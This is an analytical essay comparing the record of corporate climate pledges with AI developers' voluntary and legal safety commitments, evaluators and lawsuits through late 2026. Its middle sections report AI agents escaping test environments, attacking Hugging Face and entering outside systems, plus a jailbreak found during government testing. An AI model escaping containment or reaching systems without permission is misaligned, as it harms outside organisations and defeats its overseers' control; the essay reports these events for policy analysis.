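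How much of its emissions a company controlled also mattered. Google reduced the emissions from its own operations, where it could sign the power contracts itself, but not those of the suppliers that make its chips and concrete. About 86 percent of Microsoft's emissions are indirect. Both companies could slow their indirect emissions by building fewer data centers, but neither has chosen to.

Politics explains part of the difference among banks. Gichuki cites observers who attribute European banks' continued investment to Europe's stricter disclosure rules and calmer climate debate. But HSBC and Barclays, both British, also left the alliance, and the banks that stayed voted to close it.

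Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, argues that targets become more credible where companies face significant carbon prices, because they then have to pay for the emissions they fail to cut (Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*). Competitors would also face the carbon price, so keeping a pledge would be less of a disadvantage. The record on targets for 2020 does not clearly support him, since more of them disappeared in countries with a carbon price. But a company that drops its target in such a country still pays for its emissions, whereas BP faces no comparable charge for abandoning its promise to cut output.

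## What frontier AI developers have promised and what they have done

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose climate pledges became harder to keep as they built data centers, have also promised governments that they will develop AI safely. No law required the earliest safety promises, and no regulator could penalize a company for breaking them. Since then, legislators in Europe and three American states have passed binding rules, and California has sued one developer over its public statements about safety.

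### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies promised to do:

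1. Have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
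5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
7. Prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones. The companies intended to follow them as a stopgap until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system to monitor them.

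The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model below those thresholds.

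As written, this promise could require a company to give up a product it has spent billions of dollars on. But each company chooses its own thresholds, designs many of the tests and judges the results. A developer might decide, for example, that the risk becomes intolerable if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If its new model appears close to that threshold in a test, the company can add safeguards, hold the model back, or conclude that the test exaggerated the danger, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule it.

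The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google published one shortly before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, and Mistral had none.

### What companies could show for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories using evidence available by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

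| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 54 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

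These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can be quite different from what they did. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. A company that guards its model weights well but tells nobody how would score zero, while one that describes its access controls could get the point even if its staff ignored them. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish this evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise.

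This matters most for the security of model weights, the commitment with the lowest scores. Eleven companies scored zero, and the paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent. The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the average can't be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators. Companies have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security, but each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

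Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on the watermarking commitment, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. The scorers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

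Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its behavior because of the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment six months after making it.

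Newer checks look at individual cases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public dashboard that tracks changes to the major developers' safety policies and alleged violations of them. In July 2026, the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* described a consistent pattern in which commitments did not hold when they conflicted with releasing a model. Because the group looks for violations, its list cannot be used to estimate what share of promises companies have kept, but it does show where the wording of a promise left unclear what the company had to do.

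### Arguments over what a framework required

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires particular safeguards when a model's capability in a dangerous field reaches "High". OpenAI treated this model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and presented the decision as a precaution.

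The Midas Project argued that this classification also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

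OpenAI could be right about what it had meant, but it clarified that meaning in a document released with the model, when it already knew which reading would let it proceed. In the same document, it advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". That ability is not necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but an outsider would struggle to draw the line between them.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to resolve than the first dispute, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

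Promises to give governments early access to models have also been hard to verify. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government experts test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

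Two years later the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem and said that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The government testing that OpenAI allowed was plainly useful, but the public still had to rely on the company's word that the fix worked.

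### A pledge to pause, and some pauses

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to stay paused until the safeguards were adequate. This was one of the clearest promises any developer had made. Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Opponents of a promise like this usually argue that a developer that pauses alone lets competitors that may be less careful take the lead, which makes the world no safer. Supporters usually reply that every developer can make the same argument, so none will ever pause. They could add that the pledge mattered because it would apply when pausing was expensive. Both sides could accept a rule that made all developers pause under the same conditions, but Anthropic has no power to make one.

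Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organizations' systems.

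These decisions are the best evidence that developers will sometimes delay valuable training runs and product launches for safety, even while racing each other. However, the pauses came after agents had reached systems they had no permission to enter, whereas the Seoul commitments were supposed to stop a company before its safeguards failed. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. By autumn they faced investigators and bad publicity as well as their own policies, so it is hard to tell which of these made them stop.

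### The promise to let outsiders in

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such access could solve much of the problem with Wang and colleagues' scores, since evaluators inside a company do not have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

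Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic said that it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reported that other evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic made an arrangement much closer to what Amodei had described, this time with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.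 Anthropic cannot block the assessments, but it can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, because banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, unlike a bank, which cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

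OpenAI took longer and promised less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had spent a total of six days at the company after the July attack. (Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

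In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, the firings could weaken any outside assessment, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

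OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, drawing on UA.News, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Size or length | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management | Its own assessments, with removals in narrow categories |
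| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
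| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI described this as "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI added that nobody has yet standardized how such assessments should work, and that it has to balance access against security. Under the agreement, OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can say publicly what it was unable to check.

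But the pilot is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and Apollo can use what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All three fired researchers saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

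Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, also thought METR's assignment was extremely narrow, but he considered the agreements a reasonable first step. OpenAI plans further assessments, so it could still give evaluators the access Altman described. By December 2026, Anthropic had largely done what it promised in September, though on a small scale, and OpenAI had done part of what it promised.

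Even an evaluator with full access could miss a great deal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model's behavior outside the specific settings in which researchers test it (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Groups of agents that work together are even harder to test, and one such group attacked Hugging Face.

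### The White House Accord

On September 29, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, now the name of Musk's AI company, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR reported that the accord signaled no government regulation for now.

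The Accord originally looked as vague as the commitments of 2023, but it has since acquired deadlines. After a meeting between officials and the companies on December 3, the White House announced several dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for making sure that its models don't access outside systems in unexpected ways.
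- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same date, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying with the Accord.

It is too early to say whether the companies have kept these promises. The deadlines will at least make failures visible, which the 2023 commitments did not do. On January 1, an outsider can check whether Nvidia has hired an auditor. Judging how good the auditor is will take longer, because the published milestones don't specify how much an auditor must be allowed to see. OpenAI has already said that its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. That claim is plausible under these milestones, even though the same assessments fall short of what Altman promised two weeks earlier.

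### Laws that bind a developer to its own framework

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing voluntary promises with legal duties. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not a company has made any voluntary commitment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework. Developers that don't sign it must still meet the law's requirements some other way.

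California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to comply with it (Fortune, 2026). It also bans misleading statements about that compliance. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks a promise in it.

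If a developer's framework promises an outside test before every major release and the company skips the test to beat a competitor, it can expect criticism under the Seoul commitments, but in California it has also broken the law. If the framework had promised only to "consider" outside testing, the company would have violated neither the commitments nor the law. The law also lets the company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

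SB 53 therefore makes voluntary frameworks binding without making them stricter. It may encourage developers to promise less, just as a company worried about greenwashing claims may decide to say nothing. But the law also meant that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could go to court. The Midas Project presented its complaint as a violation of SB 53, and if the attorney general had sued, a judge rather than OpenAI would have decided what the ambiguous passage meant.

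The penalty is small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be more than fifteen times as large. A developer might reasonably decide that releasing a model a month earlier is worth more than $1 million, although penalties for several violations would add up and the developer could lose customers after a public judgment.

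New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's law because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

The attack on Hugging Face was the year's most serious incident, but California's SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law generally requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if somebody is injured or killed, or if the incident points to a much greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's servers may do a lot of damage without meeting either condition.

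California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on November 16. He used older laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which apply to any company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

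No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it had responded with detailed reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers illegal. If he wins, AI developers could be liable for misleading public claims about safety even where no AI law covers them, much as companies can be for misleading environmental claims.

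OpenAI is also bound by 20 concessions it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important concession requires directors to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity when they make decisions about safety and security. Because OpenAI needed their permission, the attorneys general had leverage that the White House lacked in 2023.

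### What developers lobbied for

In 2024, a year before California passed SB 53, its legislature passed a broader and stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho after the July attack that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

The industry then also lobbied against parts of the narrower bill. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The state Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the committee strengthened the bill's transparency rules, but that by the time the bill passed that September, lobbying had weakened it and legislators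 had given up some of its safety and liability provisions.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, while OpenAI lobbied against it. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. By then, legislators had already settled on the weaker version, and the attack had exposed gaps in it. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to protect its lead, because smaller competitors would find a demanding law harder to comply with. Supporting regulation could also reassure investigators and investors. Still, a law can be worth passing even if a company supports it partly for selfish reasons.

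The industry has also asked Congress to override state AI laws. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Senator Ted Cruz and AI companies were still pushing for this after supporters of a ban on state regulation failed to win even 50 votes in the Senate. Two election-spending groups, Leading the Future and one backed by Meta, were expected to support candidates who favored the industry's position. The policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to accept a deal in which Congress would regulate the most capable models and broadly override state laws. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, thought they should offer much less, accepting federal rules on frontier safety only if Congress blocked state laws on that subject alone.

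California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In September he and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate the largest models and their developers. If Congress instead blocks the state laws without passing its own, American developers would still have to comply with the EU's rules in Europe, but their promises to follow published safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

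## What the climate record does and does not predict for AI commitments

If Congress overrides the state laws, outsiders will have to judge how much to trust a developer's safety promises when no American AI law backs them. These promises are only a few years old, but climate pledges have a longer record and can serve as a comparison class, meaning a group of similar cases to reason from.

The climate record helps predict whether AI developers will keep their commitments only where the same causes are at work. If companies drop climate targets because nobody penalizes them for it, AI developers who face no penalty may do the same. But success in meeting electricity targets isn't evidence about AI if it came from solar power becoming cheap. Perhaps 72 percent of companies with emissions targets for 2020 met them, but that doesn't give OpenAI a 72 percent chance of keeping a safety promise.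 Those companies chose targets they could expect to reach, and the pandemic helped some of them, while a promise to withhold a finished model is a different kind of commitment.

Several writers have made the comparison. *Beware safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the idea of greenwashing to companies that mislead people about how safe their AI is or how much they prioritize safety. For example, a company might feature its safety team in the media but give the team little power. The essay argues that a company has less reason to work on safety if it gets credit without doing so. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI companies' promises to consider how their products affect the environment, but adds that even a promise made for marketing can give employees leverage to demand action.

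McKenna (2022), chair of the UN expert group, asked in *Corporations net zero commitments risk greenwashing* why emissions were still rising if so many companies were climate leaders. She attributed this to "the voluntary nature of net-zero pledges". If she is right, most AI promises have the same defect, because they are also voluntary. None of these writers tested the comparison against what AI developers did, so applying the detailed climate findings to those developers is an inference.

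### Five patterns from the climate record

Companies gained more from announcing climate targets than they lost by missing them. AI developers seem to face similar incentives, at least when a failure is quiet. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Its main rivals had retreated too, so dropping its pledge did not cost it the top place. (The seven reviewers relied largely on public documents, and several of them share the institute's concerns.)

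California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a developer can face serious consequences, but the state sued after agents had attacked another company. A developer that abandons a promise without an accident may still face few consequences. Researchers could look for a penalty in funding or sales, as they did in share prices for climate targets, but they would struggle to detect one because there are so few developers.

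Companies also tend to rewrite climate promises before they fall due, and the AI evidence matches this pattern best. Besides the four weakened pause commitments, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) cites Google's 2018 commitment, made after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed it in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Developers can easily revise these commitments because they can do so unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

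Some rewriting is reasonable, because companies wrote their early thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them. The timing of a change helps to distinguish a company that has learned more about testing from one that is backing away from its commitment. A developer has less to gain from revising a threshold a year before any model comes near it than from revising it in the week of a launch.

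Companies keep climate promises most reliably when doing so is cheap or good for business. The White House scores show that every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which seems to fit this pattern because the reports also advertise the models. The lowest scores, for protecting model weights, are weak support for the pattern because they probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. A developer whose weights are stolen loses one of its most valuable assets, so self-interest should have made that promise one of the best kept.

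Climate coalitions lost members when membership became a disadvantage, as the banks' alliance did. The AI coalitions have held together so far. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, up from 16 at the start, and notes that a set of Chinese commitments reflects them. But signing has had very few drawbacks for these companies. Politicians attacked the banks for belonging to their alliance, whereas President Trump signed the White House Accord, so a company that left it might have more to fear than one that stayed. The coalitions will face a real test when an auditor advises a member to delay a model that its rivals are about to match.

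Without a regulator, companies' climate plans improved only slowly by the Net Zero Tracker's criteria. AI developers wrote plans faster, and most leading developers published a safety framework within nine months of the Seoul summit. But verification lagged behind, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remained unclear whether companies adhered to their own frameworks. Now that the EU and California have binding rules, it will be hard to attribute any later improvement to voluntary action.

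### Four promises and four predictions

Two of these patterns, on cost and on the lack of a penalty, suggest that a developer will be more likely to keep a promise if it is cheaper to keep and easier to check. The table applies this prediction to three White House promises and one from Seoul for the calendar year 2027.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | Prediction for 2027 | Wrong if |
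|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on what models can do | Low | Easily | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a capabilities report with every new flagship model | Any of them releases a flagship model without one |
| Share risk information with governments | Low | With difficulty, because much of it is confidential | At most five of the 16 White House signatories can show that they share non-public information | Six or more can |
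| Let outsiders attack models to find dangers | Moderate, since testing can delay a launch | Fairly easily, if the testers can speak | At least one of the three releases a flagship model before outsiders have tested the final version | Testers confirm that they examined the final version of every flagship model first |
| Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | Potentially billions of dollars | Barely, because the company sets the threshold and judges the result | No Seoul signatory gives up a model by citing its threshold, unless an incident came first | One does |

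The first prediction follows from the climate record because most large companies with net-zero targets publish annual reports, even if they neglect other things. The second is based on the White House scores, in which only OpenAI and Anthropic could show such sharing with the government. It allows for only some improvement because a company gains little by documenting something that few outsiders can confirm.

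The third prediction follows from Microsoft's renewable energy goals. The company kept its easier annual goal while reportedly considering dropping its hourly one. A developer can likewise keep its general promise to use outside testers while giving them too little time with the final model, as happened with GPT-5.5. The fourth prediction follows from BP's experience, because a company that gives up a product on its own leaves the market to its competitors.

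The first prediction tells us little if it comes true, because even someone who trusts AI developers completely would expect them to publish capabilities reports. The last two are more informative because that person would expect the opposite. However, a company could cancel a model for safety reasons and never explain why, in which case the fourth prediction would appear correct even though the company had kept its promise. If a new law made any of these promises compulsory during the year, the result would no longer test voluntary commitments.

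### Applying the UN expert group's tests

The UN expert group wanted climate pledges to come with interim targets, outside verification, lobbying consistent with the pledge, and a way to remove members who broke their pledges. All four can apply to AI commitments, though not equally well.

The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord improve on the commitments of 2023 by setting deadlines. But these are deadlines for taking actions, whereas a climate target is a deadline for reaching a level of emissions. A company can appoint an auditor on time without becoming any safer. A closer equivalent to a climate target would require particular safeguards to be working before a model reaches a particular capability. The companies' frameworks set such conditions on paper, but the companies can change them.

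Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on verification. OpenAI has four outside evaluators, but they will not check whether it follows its own commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an outside reviewer check this by comparing what a company's framework required with what the company did. This is a narrower and easier task than deciding whether a model is safe.

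A developer would pass the lobbying test if it supported laws that hold everyone to promises like its own. On SB 53, Anthropic would have passed, and OpenAI would have failed until it changed its position in 2026. A company that calls outside testing essential but funds a campaign against requiring it would fail, even if it tests every model itself.

The earlier AI commitments have no organized process for removing a company that breaks them, but removal may be the wrong remedy for AI. An AI alliance that expels a careless developer loses contact with the company it most needs to influence, whereas a climate alliance loses little by expelling a small bank. A public finding that the developer broke its promise would keep pressure on the company without removing it from the group.

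### Differences that change the prediction

Thousands of companies have climate targets, but only about a dozen train the most capable AI models, so AI promises should be easier to monitor. A small group is also more likely to have one or two members who value the common good enough to provide it themselves. King and Lenox (2000) make this point in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson.

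One company's failure also does more damage in a small industry. If one company in a thousand misses its emissions target, total emissions barely change, but one careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe on its own. A small industry can also join a voluntary program as a bloc much more easily, and in the experiments on pre-emption, such programs weakened demand for laws most when every company had joined.

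The lack of an agreed unit of risk is a clearer reason for pessimism. Anyone can compare two companies' emissions in tonnes, even if they argue about scope 3. In the discussion under *Beware safety washing*, one commenter wrote that a company's emissions can be measured but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and worried that "safety-washing" would become an insult for anyone who preferred a different approach. The essay's author replied that people may also overstate how much is settled about the right approach to climate, which is fair, given how much purchased certificates can distort a company's figures. But safety is still much harder to measure than emissions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. If outsiders often failed to notice missed climate targets, they will probably find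 it harder to notice missed safety thresholds.

AI promises also come due within months, whereas a typical net-zero pledge comes due decades later. The executives who made an AI promise are usually still in charge at that point, and outsiders can learn quickly from the result. It took about two months to see that OpenAI was offering evaluators less than Sam Altman had promised. But this speed also leaves less time to turn good practice into law. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to develop its safety standards, and that an AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from a first mistake.

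A polluter passes most of the harm from its emissions to other people, while an AI developer could be among the victims of its own system. This gives developers a selfish reason to keep their promises. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why it may be weaker than it looks. After a serious accident the public would distrust every developer, so a company that cuts corners would share much of the cost with its competitors. Many AI companies are also start-ups losing large amounts of money, and their managers may worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

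The race between developers makes a safety promise that slows development harder to keep than most climate promises. A developer that spends three months on extra safety work may lose its lead, whereas a supermarket can switch to renewable power without falling behind its rivals. The closest climate case is discouraging, because BP promised to produce less oil and then abandoned the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a mathematical model of such a race to suggest a solution. In the model, developers can choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes those who break it. The results were good for society in every version of a short race, but they depend on the punishment, and the Seoul commitments contain none.

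The pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic are the strongest evidence that AI developers may do better than the climate record suggests. Google and Microsoft did nothing comparable for their climate targets, and someone relying only on climate pledges would probably not have predicted the pauses. But the pauses followed actual break-ins. An oil company that shuts down a leaking well also gives up revenue, but this doesn't show that it will produce less oil to protect the climate. Similarly, the pauses show that developers will give up revenue to contain a visible failure. They are weaker evidence of what developers will do when a model crosses a threshold without hurting anyone.

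### Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Climate pledges are only one possible comparison for AI commitments. Companies in other dangerous industries have also regulated themselves, with very different results, and the reasons for those differences matter more than the average result.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the closest match to net-zero pledges. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association's roughly 180 members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One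 of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996, using federal data on toxic releases weighted by how harmful each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates suggest that they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not help.

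Emissions across the industry nevertheless fell by nearly half over the period. An executive could have truthfully said that pollution had dropped sharply since Responsible Care began, and an American mayor could have pointed to the drop in national emissions after 2017, but neither drop would have shown that the promise worked. King and Lenox also thought a common code could act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones. Safety frameworks could do the same for AI developers, since outsiders may notice that two companies both have a framework but overlook how much the frameworks differ.

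By 2002 the industry had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Looking back, King argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on clear, impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

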